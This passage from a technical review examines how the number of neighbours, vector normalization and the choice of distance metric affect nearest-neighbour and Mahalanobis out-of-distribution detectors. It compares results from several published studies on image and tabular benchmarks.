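Calibration gives every value of k the same false alarm rate, so a better k is one that detects more OOD inputs. Researchers who have published experiments disagree about which k is best. Bahri and colleagues recommend k = 1, while Sun and colleagues use k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

### What a larger k changes

With a small k, a few anomalous reference vectors can give a novel input a low novelty score, so the theorem by Gu and colleagues requires k/n to exceed the share of anomalies in the reference set.

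A small k also makes the score noisier, though less than the density theorems might suggest. If the representations have intrinsic dimension b, the relative standard deviation of the distance to the k-th neighbour is roughly 1/(b√k), because that distance varies as the b-th root of the probability inside the ball that reaches the neighbour. For b = 10, this is about 12% for the nearest neighbour, 3% for the tenth and 0.3% for the thousandth. Noise of 12% would make the ranking of two inputs with similar densities unreliable, but it would rarely hide an input that lies 50% farther out than familiar ones.

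A large k can instead make rare familiar inputs look novel if k exceeds the size of their cluster. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so at k = 1,000 at least half of any input's neighbours come from other classes. For night scenes that make up 1% of 50,000 reference images, the problem starts above k = 500.

This would barely change benchmark averages. Even if all the night scenes moved from the bottom of the novelty ranking to the top, AUROC would fall by at most 0.01, since they are 1% of the ID data. The overall false alarm rate would still be 5% after recalibration, but a fifth of the false alarms would be night scenes. A flat curve of AUROC against k therefore doesn't show that k is harmless for every kind of familiar input.

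### Sweeps in neural representations

Bahri and colleagues varied k on two pairs of datasets. They tested whether a small fully connected network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits could detect pictures of clothing as novel, and whether LeNet5 trained on house numbers could do the same for CIFAR-10 images. AUROC fell steadily as k grew, with and without label smoothing, but they call the effect "rather small". At k = 1 with label smoothing, AUROC was 0.968 on the first pair and 0.855 on the second. Without smoothing, it was 0.954 and 0.722. They recommend k = 1 partly because it takes less computation in most search software.

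Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k, the number of neighbours, between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. On ImageNet they also varied the size of the reference set, keeping 1%, 10%, 50% or all of it. The best k was 1,000 with the full set and 10 with 1% of it.

The likely reason is that k/n, the share of the reference set inside the ball, determines the ball's size. Ten neighbours among 12,800 vectors and 1,000 among 1.28 million are both about 0.08%, so the two balls have similar sizes. The smaller set gives a noisier estimate of that size, but this hardly affected detection. For the encoder trained with a contrastive loss, average FPR95 rose from 38.5% with the full set to 39.2% with 1% of it. For an ordinary classifier, it fell from 54.7% to 54.3%.

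Subsampling can still remove small familiar groups entirely, which these averages cannot show. A group with 50 images in the full reference set has about a 60% chance of being absent from a random 1% sample, and no choice of k can correct for that.

In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) proposed a detector based on Mahalanobis distance and tuned the neighbour score as one of their baselines. They kept a random 1% of each training set and chose k from 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 by AUROC on OOD validation images. They chose k = 3 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1 for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, they chose k = 3 with all three encoders, a ResNet-50 and two transformers.

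The table compares the chosen values. The last column divides k by the average number of reference vectors per class.

| Study and reference data | Reference vectors, n | Chosen k | k/n | k as a share of a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahri and colleagues, MNIST | 60,000 | 1 | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| Bahri and colleagues, SVHN | 73,257 | 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 1% |
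| Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 200 | 0.4% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1,000 | 0.08% | 78% |
| Sun and colleagues, 1% of ImageNet | 12,800 | 10 | 0.08% | 78% |
| Kim and Yoon, 1% of CIFAR-10 | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Kim and Yoon, 1% of CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 20% |
| Kim and Yoon, 1% of ImageNet | 12,800 | 3 | 0.02% | 23% |

If we exclude the two settings that use k = 1 by default, the chosen k varies by a factor of 1,000 and k/n by a factor of about 26. So k/n transfers better than k from one reference set to another, but it varies too much to treat as a constant. As a share of a class, k is no more consistent, ranging from 1% to 78%.

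Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, report an AUROC of 0.999 for k = 5, 7 and 11, with a difference of only 0.000007. Their method uses k differently from a standard nearest-neighbour score, so this is limited evidence that k is unimportant in such scores. They link each training image to its k nearest neighbours, divide the resulting graph into clusters, and score a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster centre. Changing k therefore affects the score only indirectly, by altering the clusters. On CIFAR-100, the number of clusters fell from 167 to 90 as k rose from 5 to 9.

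Salhab and colleagues also ran a neighbour method directly on pixels, where AUROC rose from 0.529 at k = 5 to 0.542 at k = 15 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. They describe this test as supervised, and the AUROC is almost identical when the two datasets swap roles, as it would be if the method assigned each image to the dataset most of its neighbours came from. A novelty score computed from only one dataset would not normally have that symmetry, so this probably isn't a test of the neighbour novelty score either.

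### Why the sweeps disagree

Bahri and colleagues preferred k = 1, and Sun and colleagues preferred k = 50 for CIFAR-10. Reference size cannot explain this difference, because the reference sets in both studies held between 50,000 and 73,257 vectors. But the studies also differed in their encoders, normalization and number of layers. Bahri and colleagues averaged over several layers, which already removes some noise and may leave less for a larger k to remove.

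The studies also measured performance differently, with Bahri and colleagues plotting AUROC and Sun and colleagues plotting FPR95. A few noisy ID scores can noticeably raise the FPR95 threshold while barely changing AUROC, so FPR95 might favour a larger k on the same data. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their results don't show which matters most.

The gap between 10 and 3 on the 1% ImageNet samples is easier to explain. Sun and colleagues tested no values between 1 and 10, so they could not have selected 3. Kim and Yoon tested 10 and preferred 3, but they used other encoders, other OOD images and AUROC. A selected value also doesn't show how much worse the other values performed. If performance is nearly the same between 3 and 10, a small change in the validation images could move the optimum from one to the other.

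### The mean distance and the k-th distance

Two detectors with the same k can still behave differently if one uses the distance to the k-th neighbour and the other averages over all k. When the density is constant within the ball, the distance to the j-th neighbour grows like j^(1/b), and the mean of the first k distances is

mean ≈ [b/(b + 1)] · r_k

The mean distance to the k nearest neighbours equals the distance to neighbour number k·[b/(b + 1)]^b. For b = 10 and k = 100, this is roughly the 39th neighbour. Comparing the mean distance with the k-th distance at the same k therefore partly compares two neighbourhood sizes.

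Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the best k separately for each version. On ImageNet, the two versions then performed about equally well on average over four OOD datasets.

Gu and colleagues compared the two versions on 23 real datasets of numerical records, without an encoder. They scored each record against the others, with anomalies mixed into the data. They also tested an intermediate version, the square root of the mean squared distance, which gives far neighbours more weight than the plain mean. The table shows AUROC on four of the datasets, along with the best result from three other detectors: isolation forest, LOF and LODA (which combines many simple histograms).

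| Dataset | Mean distance | Root mean square | k-th distance | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| optdigits | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.842 | 0.715 (isolation forest) |
| letter | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.810 | 0.842 (LOF) |
| pendigits | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.971 | 0.962 (isolation forest) |
| mnist | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.840 (LOF) |

On optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, the neighbour score goes from worst of the four methods to best when the k-th distance replaces the mean. On the letter dataset, the same change moves it out of first place.

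The choice of k plausibly explains the size of the optdigits gap. In the public version of this dataset, the anomalies are 150 images of the digit zero, out of 5,216 images in total. Gu and colleagues set k to 3% of the sample in their tests on synthetic benchmarks, and if they did the same here, k was about 156. A zero has only 149 other zeros in the dataset, so its 156th neighbour must be a different digit. The mean distance to all 156 neighbours, however, can consist mostly of short distances to other zeros. If this explanation is right, lowering k to 140 would remove much of the k-th distance's advantage, and isolation forest might again do better.

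On the letter dataset, the anomalies seem to stand out mainly against their closest neighbours. LOF, which compares local densities, does well there, and the nearest-neighbour score gets worse as more distant neighbours gain weight. Using the mean distance to the k neighbours works like choosing a smaller k, which improves the score's performance here.

Gaps this large are unusual. The two versions differ by less than 0.02 in AUROC on 17 of the 23 datasets, and the median difference is 0.007. The k-th distance scores higher on 14 datasets and the mean on nine. On a separate group of six datasets with 30 to 4,970 features, the mean scored higher on all six, by up to 0.034. Gu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two methods on the 23 datasets, except that LOF did worse. That test concerns the typical dataset, and on data like optdigits, choosing the mean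 would still lower AUROC by 0.3.

### How often the choice changes the winner

In a rough comparison with the three other detectors, switching the neighbour score between the mean distance and the k-th distance changes which method has the highest AUROC on five of the 23 datasets. On two of those five, the neighbour score and its rival differ by about 0.0001 or less after the switch, so only three of the changes are large enough to matter. The switch never moves the neighbour score's AUROC across 0.5.

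These results come from data with anomalies in the reference set. A clean reference set contains no similar anomalies for new ones to be close to, so the mechanism suggested for optdigits doesn't apply. In neural representations, the clearest reversal is in the ranking of k values, which changes when Sun and colleagues shrink the reference set. Bahri and colleagues found only small declines from AUROCs of at least 0.72, which is well above 0.5. So changing k usually changes the size of the result without reversing it, but the experiments cover few encoders and mostly average over inputs.

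Older studies of numerical data are much broader. In *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2016), Campos, Zimek and colleagues ran 12 neighbour-based detectors on variants of 11 base datasets, with k from 1 to 100, and published graphs of all the results. LOF did significantly better than several of the others. Iglesias, Martínez and Zseby varied k in five detectors while altering the data in controlled ways. The experiments for their paper are in *Analysis of the Neighborhood Parameter on Outlier Detection Algorithms* (2024). The plain neighbour score was the most accurate of the five, but a method called SDO was more stable when its settings changed.

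The outcome of such comparisons can depend on whether researchers report each method's best result over a range of k or its average. Reporting the best result favours a method that does very well at only a few values of k, while averaging favours one that does well across the range. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 0.95 at one of ten values of k and 0.75 at the other nine, and detector B has 0.85 at all ten. A leads by 0.10 on the best result, but B leads by 0.08 on the average. *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms* warns that biased or overlooked choices of settings produce inflated or misleading results.

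### Choosing k without OOD examples

Familiar data alone cannot show which values of k best detect OOD inputs. They can help to choose a k that estimates density well, but the k with the best density estimate may not detect the most OOD inputs. *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2015) calls the choice of k "very difficult in general" when there are no labels.

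One response is to fix k in advance, as Bahri and colleagues did. They left k at 1 because they assumed that no suitable OOD validation set would exist. But their recommendation of k = 1 as a default also relies on the two sweeps, which used OOD data. The recommendation transfers to another system only if changing k has a similar effect there to the one it had for clothing and CIFAR-10 images.

Another way to choose k is to tune it on substitute outliers. Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure from Hendrycks and colleagues that relies on artificial outliers, such as distorted images. The k it selected for ImageNet was also the best on their real test sets. This is encouraging, but the result is for one encoder and is averaged over four OOD datasets. Kim and Yoon tuned on real photographs from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of their five ImageNet test sets. Using validation images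 from the same source as the test images makes choosing k look easier than it would be for an unknown hazard.

It is also difficult to know how many labelled examples are needed to choose k. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* describes a 2021 proposal by Soenen and colleagues to tune on a small labelled validation set and evaluate on a much larger set. In their comparison of six algorithms on 16 datasets, the neighbour score came close behind isolation forest. A handful of anomalies may be enough to reject a very poor k, but not to distinguish between k = 50 and k = 100. If the validation set holds 20 OOD inputs, each one that crosses the detection threshold changes the measured detection rate by five percentage points.

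Several rules choose k without labels. *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* bases the choice on the connectivity of the graph that links points to their k nearest neighbours. This suits data that form one cloud. If an encoder separates the classes by wide gaps, connecting the graph requires a k at least as large as the smallest class, and at about that value familiar inputs in that class begin to look novel. Rahardja, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Select Optimal Parameters for Neighborhood-Based Outlier Detectors?*, set both k and the alarm threshold by the consistency of neighbourhoods. No rule of this kind can distinguish a rare familiar group from a batch of corrupted records if both form small, tight clusters with the same geometry.

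A method from particle physics brings in unlabelled new data. *Guiding New Physics Searches with Unsupervised Learning* (2018) compares a benchmark sample, with density p_B, to a new sample, with density p_T, and estimates their ratio r from neighbour distances. It proposes choosing the k that minimizes the squared error of the estimated ratio r̂, averaged over the benchmark:

L = ½·∫ r̂² p_B − ∫ r̂ p_T + ½·∫ r² p_B

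The last term contains the unknown true ratio but not the estimate, so it is the same for every k and can be dropped. Sample averages can estimate the other two. For a deployed detector, the new sample would be a batch of recent inputs. If only 0.1% of them were OOD, the ratio would be close to 1 almost everywhere, and the selected k would mostly reflect how well the method fits familiar inputs. The rule also needs a batch, so it can't select k when the first novel input arrives.

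*Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) chooses k separately for each test input by computing the anomaly score at several values of k and keeping the k with the highest score. Raw distances would always select the largest k, because r_k can only grow with k, so the method uses a score meant to correct for scale. Its statistical test accounts for the selection and controls false detections. Conformal calibration could do the same if any rescaling uses data outside the calibration set, because the maximum over a fixed list of k values is itself a score. This selection rule would catch anomalies that stand out at only one value of k, but it would also flag a rare familiar group that looks novel at one large k.

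Averaging over k is the most common compromise. *Postulating Exoplanetary Habitability via a Novel Anomaly Detection Method* (2021) describes it as the usual way to compare algorithms fairly when nobody can validate k. Averaging the performance of several settings shows how a typical k does, but producing a detector requires averaging the scores themselves. The mean distance already does this, since it is the average of r₁, r₂, …, r_k. The results from Gu and colleagues therefore test this compromise directly. Averaging the distances did little harm on most datasets and helped on letter, but on optdigits it combined one informative distance with many misleading ones.

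An engineer can use knowledge of the reference set to narrow the range of k. The value of k should be larger than the largest plausible cluster of corrupted records and no larger than the smallest familiar group that the system must accept. With at most 20 duplicated errors and at least 300 night scenes, for example, values from 21 to 300 are reasonable candidates. Calibration inputs labelled by group can show whether values near 300 cause too many false alarms on night scenes. If there might be 600 duplicated errors, no k satisfies both limits, and the engineer has to clean the reference set or collect more night scenes.

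## Experiments that vary the distance metric

Changing how a detector measures distance can reverse a benchmark result, which changing the number of neighbours, k, seldom does. Normalization has the largest effects. Once every vector has the same length, the choice of distance formula usually matters much less.

### Normalization and vector length

Sun and colleagues tested the neighbour score on ImageNet with and without normalization, using a ResNet-50 that they had trained with a contrastive loss. Normalization lowered the average FPR95 by 61.05%, to 38.47%. If the reduction is in percentage points, like the other gains they report, the unnormalized score had an FPR95 of about 99.5%. If it is relative, the unnormalized FPR95 was about 98.8%. Both figures are worse than the 95% expected from guessing.

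The 99.5% is an average over four OOD datasets. FPR95 cannot exceed 100%, so it must have been at least 98% on each dataset. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, the score flagged about 0.5% of novel ones. AUROC could still have been above 0.5, and in principle as high as 0.95, if 5% of the familiar images had very high scores and the rest scored lower than almost all the novel images.

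Sun and colleagues explain the failure by vector length. In their network, ID vectors were longer than OOD vectors. If u and v meet at an angle θ,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ

so two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose the k-th neighbour of a familiar input lies at an angle of 60° and both vectors have length 10. Their distance is 10. An OOD vector of length 5, at 70° from a reference vector of length 10, is only 9.5 away, so the neighbour score ranks it as more familiar. After normalization the distances are 1.00 and 1.15, which restores the right order. In the extreme case of a vector of length zero, the distance to each reference vector is just that vector's own length, and the nearest neighbour is the shortest vector in the reference set.

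Normalization would make OOD inputs harder to detect if their vectors were longer than ID vectors. An OOD vector of length 15, at 60° from a reference vector of length 10, is 13.2 away and stands out from the familiar input in the example. After normalization, both inputs score exactly 1. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that OOD vectors can be longer than ID vectors in ready-made networks, and argue that the opposite pattern comes mostly from simple networks trained for unusually long. An engineer who has only familiar data can measure the lengths of ID vectors but cannot know whether OOD vectors will be longer or shorter. Normalization keeps length from misleading the score, but it also discards length when it might have helped.

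### Length in Mahalanobis detectors

Müller and Hein tested the usual Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance to the nearest class mean, on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets. Normalizing the vectors before computing the means and the covariance lowered FPR95 on 41 of the networks and reduced the average from 42.5% to 34.9%. FPR95 changed most on a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, falling from 95.5%, about the level of guessing, to 44.5%. Sun and colleagues' unnormalized neighbour score failed on the same kind of network. A plausible reason is that the contrastive loss compares only the directions of vectors, so training does little to control their length.

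The detector assumes that the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and Müller and Hein prove that this would keep their lengths nearly constant. If the covariance matrix has eigenvalues λᵢ and the class mean has coordinates μᵢ along the corresponding directions, the squared length has

mean = Σ(λᵢ + μᵢ²), variance = Σ(2λᵢ² + 4λᵢμᵢ²)

If vectors have a mean of zero and equal variance in each of 1,024 directions, their lengths typically differ by only about 2%. In SwinV2-B, a transformer whose vectors have 1,024 entries, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes.

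Variation in vector length directly affects the novelty score. With SwinV2-B, short vectors received low scores whether they came from familiar or novel images. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the vectors from novel images, and got worse when they shortened them. This is because, in 1,024 dimensions, ordinary variation alone gives familiar vectors an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 1,024 from their class mean. Halving a vector's length cuts that contribution to 256. It also moves the vector away from the class mean and towards the origin, but if the class means are close enough to the origin, the vector still gets a lower novelty score.

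Simple images are especially likely to produce short vectors, because an image of a single colour activates little in the network. Müller and Hein tested the detector on 17 sets of synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, that ought to be easy to detect, and counted a failure when FPR95 was 10% or more. Without normalization, the detector failed on 5 of the sets with a ConvNeXtV2 network, on 10 with SwinV2 and on 14 with a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP. With normalization, it failed on none. A detector without normalization could therefore mistake black frames from a broken camera for familiar images.

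Normalization also spread false alarms over more classes. With SwinV2-B, the familiar images wrongly flagged as novel came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 after it. If the test set was ImageNet's full 50,000 validation images, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 2,500 false alarms, which would reach about 920 classes if scattered at random. The false alarms were therefore still concentrated in some classes after normalization.

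Two of the three networks that got worse are vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg, in which vector lengths already varied about as little as the Gaussian model predicts. Their FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50, whose average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0% even though its FPR95 on NINCO, a set of images from unfamiliar classes, fell from 69.9% to 61.0%. FPR95 on the other four datasets must have risen by about five points on average, so normalization can help on some OOD datasets and hurt on others with the same network.

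Normalization can also change which version of the Mahalanobis detector performs better. The relative version subtracts the distance to the overall mean of the data from the distance to the nearest class mean, so deviations shared by all classes partly cancel. Averaged over the 44 networks, the relative version had a slightly lower FPR95 than the plain version before normalization (41.8% against 42.5%) but a higher FPR95 after normalization (38.9% against 34.9%).

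### Mahalanobis and neighbour scores on the same network

Sun and colleagues compared their normalized neighbour score with a Mahalanobis detector, using one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classification loss. The table shows FPR95.

| OOD data | Mahalanobis | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
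| LSUN (scenes) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The Mahalanobis detector does better than the neighbour score on three datasets and worse on two, and the neighbour score has the better average only because the gaps on those two are so large. The subject of the images does not explain the pattern, since iSUN and LSUN both consist of scenes. A test on only SVHN and iSUN would have led to choosing the Mahalanobis detector, which misses two thirds of LSUN.

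On ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell below the chance level of 0.5 on two collections of scenes, to 0.424 on SUN and 0.418 on Places. The neighbour score had AUROCs of 0.801 and 0.741 on the same vectors. With a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.747 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.932 for the neighbour score on OOD datasets that look clearly different from the training images.

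By contrast, across the 44 networks tested by Müller and Hein, the Mahalanobis detector had a lower average FPR95 than the neighbour score on 35 networks even without normalization, and on all 44 with it. The ranking for the ordinary ResNet-50 also differs between papers. Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 87.4% for Mahalanobis and 54.7% for neighbours, while Müller and Hein report 49.5% and 67.8%. The two papers used different trained versions of the network and mostly different OOD images.

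Müller and Hein write that the normalized Mahalanobis detector beats the neighbour score in every case they considered, but their CIFAR-100 results contain a small exception. With a ResNet-34, its FPR95 was 74.51%, compared with 74.44% for the neighbour score. Kim and Yoon found a clearer exception on CIFAR-10, where the average AUROC was 0.918 for the neighbour score and 0.908 for the normalized Mahalanobis detector. On CIFAR-100 in the same study, the ranking depended on normalization. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.669 without it and 0.828 with it, compared with 0.784 for the neighbour score.

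These comparisons change more than the metric, because one detector uses class means and the other uses individual neighbours, and in most of them only the neighbour score normalizes its vectors. A fairer comparison is with SSD+, a Mahalanobis detector that uses normalized vectors from a contrastive network. With Sun and colleagues' contrastive networks, the neighbour score had a lower average FPR95 than SSD+, at 11.1% compared with 16.5% on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% compared with 63.2% on ImageNet. But on Müller and Hein's contrastive ResNet-50, the normalized Mahalanobis detector had a slightly lower FPR95 than the neighbour score, at 44.5% compared with 47.0%.

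Differences in how the covariance is estimated may explain some of this disagreement. Sun and colleagues describe SSD+ as fitting a Gaussian to each class. If each class had its own covariance matrix, that matrix would be estimated from about 1,300 ImageNet images, too few to determine the variation in 2,048 directions without further assumptions. Müller and Hein pool all 1.28 million images to estimate a single matrix.

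### Changing only the formula

Kim and Yoon came closer to isolating the effect of the metric. Their detector normalizes the vectors and measures Mahalanobis distance to class means. They tried replacing that distance with Euclidean (L2) distance or L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries. They left out the variance term from their full method and averaged the results over three ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets.

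| Distance to nearest class mean | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.867 | 52.4% |
| L2 | 0.874 | 49.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.878 | 47.4% |
| Mahalanobis, without normalization | 0.802 | 62.9% |

The three metrics differ by 0.011 in AUROC, while removing normalization lowers it by 0.075. The metrics rank in the same order on all five OOD datasets, though the gaps vary. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, FPR95 was 31.3% for L1 and 22.2% for Mahalanobis. With the variance term added, L2 overtook Mahalanobis on textures, with an AUROC of 0.933 against 0.931.

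Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) also found small differences between metrics in an earlier study, *OODformer*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured distances to class means. Results varied by about 2%, with cosine and Mahalanobis close together and Euclidean behind. Part of the explanation is that the vectors had already passed through layer normalization, which shifts and scales the entries of each vector to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In 768 dimensions, that fixes the length at √768, or about 28, although the learned rescaling that follows can bring back some variation in length.

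The transformer was also so accurate that changing the metric could improve its results only slightly. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 0.986 against CIFAR-100 and 0.992 against LSUN. Even a drop of 0.02 from 0.986 would more than double the share of wrongly ordered pairs, from 1.4% to 3.4%.

The metric also mattered little in *AnomalyCD* (2024), which compares satellite images of one place over time to detect disasters and other sudden changes. Switching between L1, L2 and cosine distance had a small effect on average accuracy compared with switching the representation. Cosine distance did best overall, especially for explosions.

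*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* tests a weighted mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance. The method rotates, scales or shears an input to minimize its novelty score, then classifies the transformed input, so classification accuracy measures how useful the score is. The mixed neighbour score gave the best test accuracy only on ModelNet10, a set of 3D shapes. A plain neighbour score was best on MNIST, one restricted to the predicted class was best on a larger set of handwritten characters, and distance to a class prototype was best on sketches. Cosine and Euclidean distance pick the same neighbours when vectors are normalized to unit length, so a mixture can add information only through vector length or the way it averages the distances.

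### Distance concentration

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved that if the spread of distances becomes negligible compared with their average as the dimension grows, the nearest and farthest points are at almost the same distance. This is a general reason to doubt distances between high-dimensional vectors. In their experiments, the effect could appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

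This example uses 50,000 reference vectors spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and one new vector from the same distribution. The table gives typical distances from the new vector.

| Dimension of the sphere's surface | Nearest | Median | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 1.96 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 1.76 |
| 511 | 1.28 | 1.41 | 1.54 |

In this example, which has 511 dimensions, the farthest vector is only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. Novelty detection can still work, because it only requires novel inputs to be farther from their nearest neighbours than familiar inputs are. The nearest distance also becomes more stable as the dimension grows. Here it varies by less than 1% from one familiar input to another, so an OOD input whose nearest neighbour was 5% farther away would be easy to detect.

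Distance concentration makes OOD vectors harder to detect when most directions contain only noise. Suppose familiar vectors vary independently along each direction with a standard deviation of 1, and an OOD vector is shifted by 5 along one direction. If each vector's score is its distance to one randomly chosen familiar vector, AUROC is about 0.92 with ten directions but about 0.61 with 512, because the shift changes the distance less than random variation along the other 511 directions does.

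Low intrinsic dimension removes the problem in this example if the shift is along a high-variance direction. Suppose ten of the 512 directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 502 have a standard deviation of 0.05. The 502 then add little to the distance, and AUROC for a shift along one of the ten returns to about 0.92. A shift of 0.25 along one of the 502 is also five standard deviations, but it barely changes the Euclidean distance, and AUROC is about 0.50. The class subspace theorem of Yang, Kar and colleagues describes the same kind of failure in real networks.

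Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbour' Meaningful: A Converse Theorem and Implications*, proved the converse of the earlier result, showing that distances concentrate only if their relative spread vanishes. They also showed that Euclidean distances stay distinct for data generated linearly by a few hidden factors, as long as the number of relevant dimensions grows at least as fast as the total number of dimensions. They added that real data often do not meet this condition.

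If the representations in Müller and Hein's study behaved like independent noise in 1,024 dimensions, their lengths would be almost equal and normalizing them would have little effect. Normalization had a large effect on most of the networks, which is indirect evidence that their vectors are far from this idealized case. Predictions based on independent noise therefore should not be applied to them directly.

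The distance formula also affects concentration. In *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) analysed the relative contrast, which is the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest. For evenly spread data in d dimensions, it shrinks like 1/√d under both L1 and L2, but is about 29% larger under L1. They therefore favoured L1 over L2, and fractional distances (Lp with p < 1) over L1. In Kim and Yoon's experiment, however, L1 did worse than L2 on every OOD dataset, so greater contrast among familiar vectors does not necessarily separate them better from novel ones.

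### Hubs

High dimension also causes hubness, in which a few reference vectors become neighbours of very many inputs. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed in *Hubs in Space* that hubness grows with intrinsic dimension and that the hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data or of a cluster. A vector near the centre is slightly closer than average to everything. When all distances are nearly equal, this small difference is enough to make it a near neighbour of inputs in every direction. In low dimensions, an input far from the centre usually has a closer neighbour in its own area.

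A corrupted reference record does the most damage to novelty scores when it is a hub, meaning a neighbour of many inputs. One such record near the centre could lower the scores of thousands of inputs, while the same record at the edge would affect very few. Without normalization, any very short vector can become a hub. Normalization removes this kind of hub, but not all hubs. In networks whose vectors have no negative entries, such as ResNets, all vectors share a broad common direction, and reference vectors close to that direction can still be neighbours of many inputs. Subtracting the average vector before normalizing should reduce this effect.

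An engineer can check for hubs using only familiar data, by counting how often each reference vector appears among the k nearest neighbours of calibration inputs. With 10,000 calibration inputs, 50,000 reference vectors and k = 50, the average count is 10. If a few vectors have counts in the thousands, the images that produced them are worth inspecting.

### Whitening and locally adapted scores

Whitening gives every direction the same variance. It helps when OOD inputs differ from familiar ones along directions in which familiar inputs vary little. In the example with ten strong and 502 weak directions, whitening raises the AUROC for a shift along a weak direction from 0.50 to 0.61. But it also raises the noise in the 502 weak directions to the level of the strong ones, so the AUROC for a shift along a strong direction falls from 0.92 to 0.61. Choosing to whiten therefore means guessing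 which directions OOD inputs will differ along. Whitening is a practical example of Le Lan and Dinh's argument that a change of coordinates can change which inputs look novel.

Whitening also assumes that one covariance matrix suits the whole dataset. Müller and Hein measured how far the variance of individual classes deviates from the shared matrix, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement. Normalization lowered the deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for another transformer, DeiT3-B. The deviation stayed at 0.05 for one of the two augreg transformers that did worse with normalization.

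Whitening before a neighbour search requires choosing a covariance. The Mahalanobis detectors above use the within-class covariance. The covariance of the whole dataset also includes the differences between class means, so whitening with it shrinks distances along the directions that separate the classes. None of the experiments above compares neighbour search with and without whitening while keeping everything else fixed, so the success of Mahalanobis detectors does not show that whitening would improve the neighbour score.

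Locally adapted scores allow the shape of the data to differ between regions. Ahmadian and colleagues replace the plain neighbour distance with a likelihood ratio that adapts to the region around each input. A simple way to get a similar effect is to estimate a separate covariance for each input from its k nearest neighbours. With k = 50 in 512 dimensions, however, the 50 vectors can vary in at most 49 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 463 is zero. The engineer has to choose a replacement value, which determines how heavily the score penalizes an input for leaving the local surface. The approach also assumes that the neighbours are close to the input. If an input is far from all the data, its 50 nearest vectors may come from several classes, and their covariance then describes the gaps between classes.

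### Combining several metrics

Domain knowledge can show that a metric is wrong. *Machine Learning in Astronomy* (2019) gives an example of three galaxies where a scientist would want galaxy A to stand out, but Euclidean distance picks out galaxy B. Most pixels in a spectrum record the continuum, the smooth background light, and these outweigh the few that contain emission lines. In a spectrum of 1,000 pixels, a difference of 0.1 in every continuum pixel gives a distance of about 3.2, while a difference of 1 in each of five emission-line pixels gives only about 2.2. Giving the emission lines more weight would correct the order, but the astronomer has to know beforehand that they matter.

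Researchers who don't know which differences will matter can use several metrics at once. Chaini, Bianco and Mahabal (2025) propose DiMMAD, an ensemble of distance metrics for finding anomalies in astronomical surveys, and describe it as equivalent to using several geometries in the same feature space. *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra* (2025) also tries several metrics, because no single score can find every kind of anomaly, but its score is the distance between a galaxy's spectrum and a neural network's reconstruction of it. *Thinking in Groups* (2024) uses a set of scores that includes the average distance to five neighbours, measured with both L2 and cosine distance.

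An ensemble's novelty scores still depend on how it combines the metrics. Distances under different metrics have different scales, so the metric with the largest values dominates their sum. Converting each distance to a rank among calibration scores avoids this. However, averaging the ranks favours anomalies that look moderately novel under most metrics, and can hide one that only a single metric detects.

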